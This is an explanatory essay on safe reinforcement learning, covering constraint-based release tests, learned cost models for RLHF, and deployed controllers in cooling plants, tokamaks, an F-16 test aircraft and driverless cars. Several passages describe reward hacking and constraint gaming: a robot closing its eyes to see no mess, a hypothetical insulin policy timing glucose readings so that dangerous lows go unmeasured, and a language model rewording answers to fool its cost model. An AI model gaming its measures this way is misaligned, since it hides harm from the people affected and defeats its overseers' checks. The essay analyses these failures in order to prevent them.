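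Others treat safety as a condition of release. Oh and colleagues argue that some failures are never acceptable, and they want engineers to specify a system's operating conditions and guarantee that these failures won't happen under them. This makes the system easier to audit, because an inspector can check the requirement without weighing deliveries against lives. The people who benefit from higher performance are also often not the ones who get hurt. A faster delivery route benefits the company, while pedestrians bear much of the risk.

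The case for a safety condition is strongest when harm is rare and severe, because developers weighing performance against harm at release can measure performance much more precisely. After 1,000 test trips without a serious crash, an operator knows the average return quite well, but the true crash rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. When harm is frequent, mild and reversible, such as wear on a valve, developers can measure both, and a penalty for harm works well.

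Even people who insist on a safety requirement have to decide how strict it should be, and it helps to know how much performance a stricter limit would sacrifice. An operator could use the trade-off curve to choose a limit, commit to it, and then refuse to release any policy that fails to meet it, however well the policy performs. This stops a developer from loosening the limit after seeing how much return a dangerous policy would achieve.

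### What an operator should measure

An operator can plot the trade-off curve by training policies at several cost limits and measuring both return and cost on fresh episodes. The curve should exclude policies that exceed their limit. If the return barely changes around the chosen limit, tightening it sacrifices little performance. If the return drops sharply, the operator should train the policies for longer before concluding that safety requires giving up that much return, because policies under a tighter limit may just need more data.

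The curve needs enough training runs to be readable. If returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the difference between two limits, with three runs at each, has a standard error of about 8 per cent, so a real loss of 10 per cent could easily go unnoticed. The operator should also compare the worst episodes at each limit, not just the averages.

To find the slack, the operator can train a policy solely to minimise cost and compare its cost with the limit. Vaswani and colleagues show that a program can estimate the slack to within a factor of two, usually with far fewer samples than it needs to learn under a strict limit. If the slack is small, the operator will probably need a lot of data, a better model or a safer machine.

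The most useful thing to measure about a filter is how many of its interventions were necessary. In a simulator, the operator can replay each blocked action and check whether the system could still have avoided harm. If it usually could, the filter lowers performance without adding safety, and a more accurate model would recover some of the lost return. If it usually could not, the loss comes from the safety requirement itself, and only a change to the machine or its task would reduce it.

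## Whether the harm can be specified

An operator who counts crashes or unnecessary interventions has already decided what to treat as harm. All the guarantees described so far cover a stated measure, such as minutes of low glucose or crashes per trip. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, object that the main danger lies in whatever the measure leaves out. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour "that the user never considered".

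Harm is easier to specify for some tasks than for others. Doctors know the few main ways an insulin dose can hurt a patient, but a household robot or a chatbot can do harm in more ways than anyone could list. Even a familiar harm, such as unfairness, can be measured in several ways. In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues used an algorithm to predict whether students would get good grades. It reliably enforced each of five popular definitions of fairness, but the user still had to decide which one to enforce.

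### Side effects and reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes two ways a badly chosen objective can cause harm even if the program learns perfectly. One is a *side effect*, which is damage that the objective doesn't mention. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can foresee every possibility.

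Amodei and colleagues considered several versions of a general penalty for changing the environment and found problems with each. If the penalty grows with the difference between the room now and the room at the start, the robot has a reason to stop people from moving their own chairs. Comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing avoids that problem, but doing nothing can be dangerous when the robot is already holding a heavy box. Another version penalises the robot's power over its surroundings, measured by how many outcomes it can choose between. By that measure, a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts no more than a light switch, and the robot might break a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) reports more success with inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as incomplete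 and avoids side effects to some degree.

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and closes its eyes. If the robot is instead rewarded for using bleach, it may pour bleach down the drain. Under ordinary conditions, a robot that uses more bleach probably cleans more, but this connection breaks once the robot tries to maximise bleach use, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

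### How a policy can game a constraint

A separate limit on harm has the same weakness, because something has to measure the harm. Suppose a patient has no continuous glucose sensor, and a learning program chooses both the insulin doses and the times of six finger-prick readings a day. The doctor allows at most one reading below 70 mg/dL every ten days. The patient's glucose is currently below that level for 30 minutes each night. If the readings came at random times of day and night, about 2 per cent would be low, or one every eight days, which exceeds the limit.

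The program can meet the limit by moving all the readings to the afternoon, so that the lows continue undetected. It could then raise the evening dose, which would reduce high readings and increase its reward while making the nights more dangerous. This policy would pass a release test at 95 per cent confidence because it does produce fewer low readings, and more data would only make its approval more certain.

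The doctor can prevent this by setting the reading times, so the program has no control over the measurement. Amodei and colleagues suggest other defences, such as combining several measures of the same goal and adding trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that trigger an alarm if the program exploits them. They warn that one behaviour might distort every measure at once and that a very capable program might detect a trip wire.

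Defenders of constraints can reply that a list of limits doesn't have to be complete to be useful, since a designer can add a limit whenever a new kind of harm appears. This works well when the harm is visible and patients or bystanders can recover from it, but badly when the first instance is a death or when the harm stays hidden, as it does in the example.

### Learning the limit from people

Some researchers would rather have a program learn what counts as harm, for example from expert demonstrations, than ask a designer to write a formula. If skilled drivers with a known destination keep avoiding a shortcut, a program can infer that some rule forbids it. But the drivers may be avoiding a school or just a rough surface, and their routes don't show which, or how serious a violation would be. Good demonstrations are also expensive and sometimes impossible to collect, as *Safe Reinforcement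 Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* points out.

Comparisons need less expertise. People look at two outcomes and say which is safer, and the program looks for costs $C$ that explain their choices. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, is

$$\Pr(A \text{ judged safer than } B) = \sigma\big(C(B) - C(A)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If outcome B's cost is 1 higher than outcome A's, people are expected to pick A as safer 73 per cent of the time, and if it is 2 higher, 88 per cent. These percentages depend only on the difference between the costs, so adding 100 to both doesn't change them. Comparisons can therefore rank outcomes but can't show which are acceptable. Researchers often also label each outcome safe or unsafe, and train the program to give safe ones a cost below zero.

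Even then, the average can be wrong. Suppose eight delivery trips each come in 5 units under the limit, one goes 5 over and one goes 85 over, so the average trip is 5 over. A program might learn costs of −5 for each of the first eight trips, 3 for the ninth and 6 for the tenth. These costs rank the trips correctly and have the right signs, but they average −3.1, so the policy appears to meet the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* argues that this error is common because one failure often leads to others, as when a robot that hits an obstacle stays among hazards. It proposes pushing the learned cost of unsafe outcomes above zero by a set margin. This makes the estimate more cautious, but the designer has to choose the margin, and a label of "unsafe" doesn't distinguish an excess of 5 from one of 85.

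People can also state rules. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis, Dargasz (2025) trained a simulated agent to carry a package over a narrow bridge where people sometimes stood or fell into the water. At first the agent had no rule about drowning, so it ignored anyone in the water. A judge then told it which obligation it had missed and why, and it added a rule that a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue. It learned which rule comes first in a conflict the same way. A shield can enforce prohibitions, such as not pushing anyone off the bridge.

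Anyone can read such rules, and they apply wherever the same facts hold. But the agent learned about drowning only after it had ignored someone who was drowning, and the judge in these experiments was a simple program. The agent could also learn to put rescue first and so push one person into the water to reach another. Dargasz considers this arguably justifiable, but many people would disagree, and writing the rule down makes the disagreement visible but doesn't resolve it.

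### Safe RLHF

Language models are a good test of learned limits because nobody has a formula for identifying harmful answers. Developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In this setup, the state is the user's prompt and the action is the whole answer, so each episode has one step.

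A single reward mixes two goals that often conflict, since refusing a dangerous request is safe but unhelpful. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated them. Their annotators labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the labels trained a cost model, which minimises

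$$-\log\sigma(C_w - C_b)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_w C_w)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_b C_b)$$

where $C_w$ and $C_b$ are the costs of the more and less harmful answer. Each $s$ is +1 if the annotators labelled that answer harmful and −1 if they labelled it safe. The first term fits the comparison. The other two push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a harm score of at most zero. They found this too hard to guarantee by reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score, which allows some harmful answers. They enforced this limit with a Lagrange multiplier. They trained a small model, Alpaca-7B, in three rounds. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model and added the successful prompts to its training data. Human evaluators judged the final model more helpful and less harmful than the original.

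### A high-confidence version

Safe RLHF doesn't specify how sure the developer must be that the average cost is within the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added such a requirement, using the Seldonian framework. Their method, HC-RLHF, first trains a candidate under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

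$$\text{mean cost} + K \times \text{standard deviation} \le \tau, \qquad K = 4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

$\tau$ is the threshold, $B$ is the number of answers in a training batch, $n$ is the number in the final test, and $t$ is the constant from Student's t-test. With $B$ = 128, $n$ = 4,000 and δ = 0.1, $K$ is about 0.5, so the average cost must stay about half a standard deviation below the threshold. The candidate must then pass a single t-test on separate prompts, as in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, with $\tau$ as the limit on its average cost.

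Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues applied the method to three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. The table compares HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on the two larger models, with another language model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. The first two rows use 100 test prompts, and the last row uses a separate set on topics such as crime and privacy.

| Percentage of HC-RLHF wins / ties / losses | LLaMA3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
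|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55 / 15 / 30 | 57 / 14 / 29 |
| Harmlessness | 46 / 25 / 29 | 49 / 18 / 33 |
| Overall, on safety prompts | 28 / 55 / 17 | 35 / 45 / 20 |

The gain in helpfulness is fairly clear, but the gain in harmlessness is less certain. If the two methods were equally harmless, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as the one observed about 6 per cent of the time for LLaMA and 10 per cent for Qwen.

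They also tried five thresholds on LLaMA3.2-3B: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, where lower is stricter. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. They tested each threshold only once and acknowledge that one run is too few to establish a failure rate.

In a test of the guarantee itself, HC-RLHF ran 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with δ = 0.1 and a threshold of 0, and never returned a model above the threshold. Thirty independent runs without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 9.5 per cent, just below the permitted 10 per cent. But these runs drew their 1,000 training examples by resampling the same data, so they are weaker evidence than runs on 30 fresh data sets would be. Every candidate also passed its safety test, so the experiment did not show that the test can reject an unsafe model.

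### Where the guarantee stops

If $H$ is the real harm an answer does and $C$ its score from the cost model, then the average harm in use is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[H] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[C] + \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[C] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[C]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[H - C]$$

HC-RLHF bounds only the average score on the test prompts. The bound doesn't cover the change in score when users send different prompts, or the cost model's average error. With 4,000 test answers and a standard deviation of 10, the t-test's margin for chance is only about 0.2. A larger test could remove at most that 0.2, while the change in score and the cost model's error could be many times larger.

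The threshold of zero also has no fixed meaning. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safe and unsafe labels that Dai and colleagues used. Each comparison involves two answers to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to every score for that prompt doesn't change how well the model fits the data. An average score below zero therefore doesn't establish that people would call the answers safe.

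### Limits on the worst answers

An average score can hide a few terrible answers, so some researchers have constrained the worst-scoring answers. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that maximises the reward of the worst fraction of answers to each prompt. The method then averages over prompts, so it can still miss a few dangerous prompts among many harmless ones.

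Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Their method, RAD, sorts the costs of each model's answers and compares the two models at every rank. It then adds up the improvements and requires a total of at least κ:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

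$Q(q)$ is the cost at rank $q$, so $Q(0.9)$ is higher than the cost of 90 per cent of answers. The weight $w$ determines how much each rank counts.

With equal weights, this constraint can miss the problem it was designed for, because it ignores ranks where the new model is worse. Suppose 90 per cent of the reference model's answers cost 0 and the rest cost 10. If 90 per cent of the new model's answers cost −20 and the rest cost 30, the total improvement is 0.9 × 20 = 18. This meets a κ of 10, the value used in the experiments, although the worst answers have become far worse. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth makes the total zero, and the new model fails. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if no rank gets worse, and that training usually comes close to meeting this condition.

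The paper tests seven ways of weighting costs on Qwen2.5-3B. The cost model rated 93 per cent of Safe RLHF's answers safe, compared with 97 per cent for the version that weights only the worst costs. Two of the seven versions scored lower than Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of hostile prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini preferred the worst-costs version on 29 per cent of prompts and Safe RLHF on 25 per cent, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. The clearest gain, 30 per cent against 21, came from a version whose weights rise steadily with cost.

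All these methods rely on learned scores, as does *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), which leaves the language model unchanged and trades reward against cost during generation. If the cost model gives a dangerous answer a low score, that answer falls outside the measured tail, whatever weights are chosen.

### Errors in the cost model

The best evidence of such errors comes from *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, in which Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) built an alternative to Safe RLHF's cost model from 2,500 answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe. Human experts then checked both cost models' ratings of a Safe RLHF model's answers to 1,000 prompts. Safe RLHF's cost model rated only 94 answers safe, and the experts agreed on 86. The new cost model rated 786 safe, and the experts agreed on 714. Safe RLHF's cost model had therefore wrongly flagged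 at least 628 safe answers.

Particular words seem to explain many of these errors. Safe RLHF's cost model rated as harmful an answer that advised a novelist to call a locksmith. It also rated as harmful a refusal to help steal government data, apparently because the refusal contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical". Pandit and colleagues warn that the same fault can cause the model to miss a harmful answer that avoids such words. A language model trained against this cost model could then lower its score by changing its wording, just as the insulin program lowered its count of low readings by changing the time of day.

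The experts also found that about 9 per cent of the answers each cost model rated safe were harmful. The figure for the rival cost model fell to 6 per cent on answers from a language model trained to get safe ratings from it. The experiment so far gives no sign that the language model learned to exploit the cost model's errors, although a model that writes fewer harmful answers would lower this percentage anyway. Pandit and colleagues ran the comparison on their own test prompts, so the large difference between the cost models needs independent confirmation. The word "certifiable" in their title refers to a bound on the average score, so it doesn't cover these errors either.

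Pandit and colleagues also argue that comparisons outweigh the safety labels, since five answers have only five labels but ten possible comparisons. That argument doesn't fit the formula that Dai and colleagues published, in which every comparison includes the labels of both answers. Sensitivity to words is the better-supported explanation.

More fundamentally, there may be no single correct cost to learn. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explicitly makes the usual assumption that a true cost function exists and that people's comparisons follow it according to the Bradley-Terry model. If doctors and patients disagree about whether frank advice on overdoses is harmful, a cost model will learn a mixture of their views that both groups may reject.

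### When the prompts change

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues say that HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that prompts in use resemble those in the data. They note that harmful prompts that were rare may become common, and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. Kwon and colleagues found a similar loss of safety when diabetes policies were applied to new patients. Unlike those patients, some chatbot users deliberately search for inputs that will defeat the system's training.

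*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared the prompts in common safety tests with those in one training set. Kinds of harm that were rare in the training set, each accounting for under 5 per cent of its prompts, together made up 14 per cent of the training prompts but 39 per cent of the test prompts. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of prompts about the well-covered harms and 20 per cent of prompts about the rare ones. Its overall rate would be 4.5 per cent on the training mixture and 9 per cent on the test mixture. A developer who had shown that the rate was below 5 per cent on the training mixture would find the same model at nearly twice that limit on the test mixture.

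Better training can reduce this loss. The method in the same paper cut harmful answers about malware and cyberattacks from 24.2 to 3.8 per cent, although these topics made up only 2.1 per cent of the training prompts. If the kinds of harm are known, a developer can also test each one separately and recalculate the overall rate when the mixture changes. Separate testing doesn't help with a new way of phrasing a request, or with a kind of harm the developer hasn't identified.

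### Testing whether a learned measure tracks harm

A developer could have people, instead of the cost model, judge the answers in the final test. If independent judges read all 4,000 answers in a test set like HC-RLHF's and found none harmful, the developer could claim with 95 per cent confidence that at most about one in 1,300 answers to such prompts is harmful. The cost model would still guide training. Its errors there would make the trained model less useful or the test harder to pass, but could no longer make an unsafe model look safe.

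The developer should repeat these judgements at several points during training. If the cost score keeps falling while people find more harm, the language model has learned to exploit the cost model. The judges should include people whom the answers affect, and they should record disagreements instead of averaging their judgements. Even careful judges can be wrong about advice that people act on, such as medical advice, so the developer also needs to compare the scores with what later happened to users.

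Harms that nobody has considered are harder to test for, but an experiment could imitate them. Researchers could remove every example of one of the 14 categories from the cost model's training data, measure how often the model still recognises that kind of harm, and repeat this for each category. If the model caught most of the missing harms, the critics' case would be weaker, at least for harms that resemble known ones. If it caught few, its guarantee should cover only the listed harms. Once a system is in use, its operator can also estimate directly how much the list leaves out by counting the reported incidents that fit none of the categories, though this count misses harms that people don't notice or report.

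## Which guarantees deployed systems rely on

Engineers have given learned policies control of cooling plants, fusion experiments and a fighter aircraft, and driverless taxis carry passengers every day. The developers had to proceed without a complete list of harms or a perfect model. How they protect against a bad policy depends largely on how quickly a failure can develop and whether an older controller can take over.

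### Building cooling with the old controller on standby

A chiller plant makes cold water for a large building, and its controller decides how many chillers, pumps and cooling towers to run and at what temperatures. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The reward was the negative of the energy used.

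The learned policy and Trane's rule-based controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. In hours with similar weather and cooling demand, the learned policy used about 9 per cent less energy at the campus and 13 per cent less at the other site. The savings were smaller in hot weather, when the equipment runs near full capacity and there are fewer ways to operate it, so savings over a full year might differ.

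*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats these trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting deployment. It doesn't count Google's own data-centre cooling as reinforcement learning unless a public primary source confirms it. Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm is similar to the one that controls cooling in those data centres, but they report results only for the two buildings.

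Every five minutes, the policy considers up to 100,000 combinations of settings. All of them obey 59 limits on the settings themselves, which a program can check before it sends a command. Another 24 limits apply to later sensor readings, such as the temperature of the supply water. Ten neural networks predict the most extreme value each reading will reach in the next 15 minutes, and the policy keeps an action only if

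$$\mu + \sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ the spread among the ten networks and $u$ the limit. It then usually picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty.

This works like a safety filter but has no proof of safety, because the filter's model is learned. If prediction errors followed a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, an action that only just passed the check would still break the limit 16 per cent of the time. The true risk could be higher, since ten networks trained on the same data may make the same mistake.

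Luo and colleagues also considered penalties and strict guarantees. They found it very hard to obtain sensible penalty weights, which supports Ramirez and colleagues' case for explicit limits. They judged it impossible to guarantee that future readings would stay within limits, and the operators could tolerate small violations. The learned policy met most limits about as often as Trane's controller did. Both sometimes broke a limit because the building's managers, who had never had to write down such rules before, had set it too tight.

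The engineers retrained the policy daily throughout the trials, and it used 5 per cent of its decisions to try actions that looked promising but uncertain, or about 14 experiments on each day it was in control. These experiments were necessary because Trane's controller followed fixed rules, so its records showed little about the effects of other settings. Networks trained on those records predicted energy use well without using the settings at all. The engineers therefore tested each new model against known facts, such as that two chillers use more power than one when demand is low. They eventually trained only on data from days when the learned policy was in control, although they had about ten times as much data from Trane's controller.

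The most dependable protection was the old controller. It ran the plant by default, and the learned policy took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the old controller automatically if the policy broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Google's team and the building-management provider could also switch the policy off. In each case, a person had to turn the policy on again. The building's own control system also checked commands and could alter unsafe ones. This arrangement suits a chiller plant because a bad setting rarely does serious damage in the minutes before it is reversed.

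The fallback can't detect every fault, however. In one case, a sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe. The 45°F limit applied to the pipe, so the policy learned to set the chiller to 47°F. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for poor calibration. But if the pipe's sensor was the faulty one, the water was really at 47°F, above the limit, even though the pipe's reading complied. The learning algorithm had no way to determine which sensor was wrong, although an engineer could have checked with a reliable thermometer.

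### A data-centre policy learned from records

The Google trials relied on experiments in a working plant. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained their policy entirely on old records, without such experiments or a simulator. The policy sets the fans and water valves of the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a Chinese data centre that hosts a large video-sharing website. The records covered 15 to 20 months for each room.

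During 2024, the policy ran for more than 2,000 hours. The cooling units' energy use, as a share of the servers', fell by 14 to 21 per cent. In the first room it fell from 4.3 per cent at the start to 3.4 per cent at best, so the saving was about 1 per cent of what the servers consumed. The largest savings come from comparing autumn days with a few hours in May, and other changes between those dates may explain part of them. A fairer test compared two successive fortnights in June and July, when the policy controlled four units. The policy again used less energy than the ordinary controllers at every level of server demand.

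The policy's protection against overheating is a penalty in the reward. For each temperature sensor in the aisles that supply cold air, the penalty is proportional to

$$\ln\big(1 + e^{\,T - 25}\big)$$

where $T$ is the temperature and 25°C is the limit. This gives about 0.05 at 22°C, 0.7 at the limit and 3 at 28°C. Training also keeps the policy close to the actions in the records, and the software smooths each command by averaging it with the previous four.

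A fixed penalty gives no guarantee, but Zhan and colleagues report no temperature violations in the data centre. In a test room they built with 22 servers, making the penalty for hot aisles five or ten times heavier had little effect on energy use. This may be one of the easier tasks, where a wide range of penalty weights works. In the same test room, two other learning methods saved energy by letting the air get too warm. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a study in which penalties did much worse than a policy that first imitated existing control and then had its unsafe actions corrected.

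By the 3/*n* rule, 2,000 hours without a violation are compatible with a true rate of one every 670 hours, or about one every four weeks. The data centre's operator relied on a staged rollout instead of such a calculation. The policy controlled four units per room, then six, then all ten or eleven, while ordinary controllers ran any remaining units. A bad policy in the first stage would have affected only part of the room. That protection disappeared once the policy controlled every unit. In the deployed system that Zhan and colleagues describe, commands go directly to the cooling units, with no automatic return to the old controllers. The policy doesn't learn while it runs, but engineers can retrain it on new records every few months.

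### Fusion experiments that last seconds

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have broken apart. Its controller must keep the plasma in the right shape and away from the walls. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center demonstrated a learned controller on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) explains that the usual approach estimates the plasma's position and shape from magnetic measurements, then adds separate control loops for current, shape and location. The learned policy replaced these steps by reading the magnetic measurements directly and commanding all 19 control coils.

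The policy learned in a simulator that combined the physics of the plasma with models of the coils and their power supplies. Uncertain properties of the plasma varied between episodes. If the simulated plasma broke an operating limit or entered a state where the physics model was unreliable, the episode ended with a large penalty. The finished policy then ran on the real machine, TCV, without further learning, and the penalties did not guarantee that it would avoid those conditions there.

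No person could act as a backup in such an experiment. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), which applies the approach to a tokamak in San Diego, notes that instabilities can grow within milliseconds. Either a second controller must recognise the problem and regain control of the plasma in that time, or automatic systems must limit the coil currents and end the experiment. Ending it is an acceptable fallback for a research machine whose experiments last a few seconds, but a sudden loss of plasma can strain the structure, and a power station could not tolerate many such losses.

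A safety filter for a tokamak would also need an estimate of the plasma's position and shape, because these determine whether the plasma is still recoverable. Engineers who remove that estimate from the controller may therefore have to keep it for the filter.

Researchers have since applied the method to other machines. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) deals with the plasma's height, one of the hardest quantities to hold steady. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) addresses the problem that some sensors may be missing, which affects any policy that uses raw measurements. It cites earlier work on WEST in France and on HL-3 in China, where the training model was built from the machine's data. Such a model can capture effects that the equations leave out, but it is least reliable in states the machine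 has rarely visited, including the dangerous ones.

To judge how safe these controllers are, an operator would need to know how often they lose the plasma compared with ordinary controllers running the same experiments. Shape accuracy during successful runs doesn't measure this.

### A fighter aircraft with two layers of backup

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls. *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* (Trimble) reports that programs from four developers first flew it in December 2022. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes 21 test flights that led to mock dogfights with a crewed F-16, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

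Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes how its programs trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where they fought millions of dogfights a day against increasingly capable opponents. Before a flight, a program was expected to win more than 90 per cent of the matches it began with the advantage and lose fewer than 10 per cent of those in which it had to defend itself. Engineers then tested it on the aircraft's hardware. In the air, the test rules required the aircraft to fly at 10,000 feet or higher and stay at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft.

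Real flights still differed from the simulator. Pilots noticed that the program approached its target too aggressively when about to fire, and recommended limiting its closing speed based on distance. Engineers added this rule to the training, and Shield AI says that precision and safety improved immediately. The program therefore changed between flights, but it learned in simulation.

The aircraft's main protection is much older than the learned programs. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, a system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Engineers proved this system in the late 1990s, and the school left it unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called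 the learned programs "completely unproven" but said the flights were no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. His argument depends on the safety trips and the pilots, so it would apply equally to a program trained another way.

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to disengage the program during the dogfights, but this is weak evidence about the program itself. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights, the true rate at which pilots would need to disengage it could be as high as 13 per cent of flights. Kohler also doesn't say how many automatic trips occurred, and these could have ended a dangerous manoeuvre before a pilot needed to act.

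A safety trip is an abrupt change, and Gray says the situation seems to get worse before it improves. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a smoother alternative on the X-62A in September 2024. Their filter repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft now began a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees. The smallest safety margin along that predicted path is $h$. The filter then blends the two commands:

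$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

$\beta$ sets how late the filter steps in. With $\beta = 1$, the backup has 5 per cent of the control at a margin of 3, 37 per cent at a margin of 1, and full control at zero margin. The filter treats a state as safe only if this particular turn would work from there, so it may block some manoeuvres from which the aircraft could have recovered in another way. This test avoids computing the whole recoverable set, which would be very demanding for the eight variables in the filter's model.

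The aircraft completed 14 tests over five flights, including some in which a pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In the altitude test, it stayed between the floor of 18,700 feet and the ceiling of 22,700 feet. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the force on the aircraft exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g, because the aircraft responded to commands with a short delay. Singletary and colleagues still count every test as a success. An engineer could allow for the delay by setting the enforced limit slightly below the true one.

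A human flew these tests, so they don't show how the filter performs with a learned policy, which might spend much more time near the limits. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a related filter with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

Safety engineers planned for the filter to fail as well. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a proposed flight test, calls the human safety pilot the last line of safety. It adds enough space around the aircraft for the pilot to recover after the filter has let the aircraft cross a boundary. The pilot can back up the filter only if the boundary leaves this space.

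The latest tests keep the same arrangement. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 interceptions of a real T-38 jet in eight flights, using a live infrared sensor instead of simulated target data. The announcement uses the term "AI agent" and doesn't mention reinforcement learning, so it is only indirect evidence for learned policies like those Shield AI trained. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* adds that tests in April 2026 also covered stronger rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within user-set limits. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* notes that every test flight has a human safety pilot aboard. More than three years after the first flights, the evidence therefore supports supervised testing, but there is little evidence about flying without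 a pilot.

### Driverless cars and the limits of crash statistics

Self-driving cars have far more operating experience. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles with no human driver by December 2025, and 200 million by February 2026.

In the best published comparisons, Waymo's cars do better than human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a study by Kusano and colleagues of the first 7.1 million miles, in which the cars had 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers and 55 per cent fewer police-recorded crashes. A later study of 56.7 million miles divided crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's own researchers carried out these studies, but insurance data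 also show fewer claims. Over 25.3 million miles, property damage claims were 88 per cent lower than for the general driving population and injury claims were 92 per cent lower. Compared with recent cars with driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

Like the release test of Thomas and colleagues, these studies check whether the new system does less harm than current practice. But they evaluate the whole car after release, without randomly assigning trips to self-driving cars or human drivers. Researchers must correct for differences in roads, vehicles and the reporting of minor crashes. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company said that nobody had found fully satisfactory measures for such a comparison, and that data on the most severe crashes were limited.

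Severe crashes are still scarce even at this scale. American traffic causes roughly one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused about two deaths over the distance Waymo had covered by the end of 2025. By the 3/*n* rule, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate was below one per 100 million.

Crash statistics reveal even less about reinforcement learning, because a crash report records what the car did and can't show which component made the decision. Fewer intersection crashes could result from sensors that detect cross traffic earlier, a written rule that makes the car wait, or a learned policy that selects safe gaps. Waymo's researchers have published experiments that use reinforcement learning to refine driving policies, but those experiments don't establish what software runs in the taxis.

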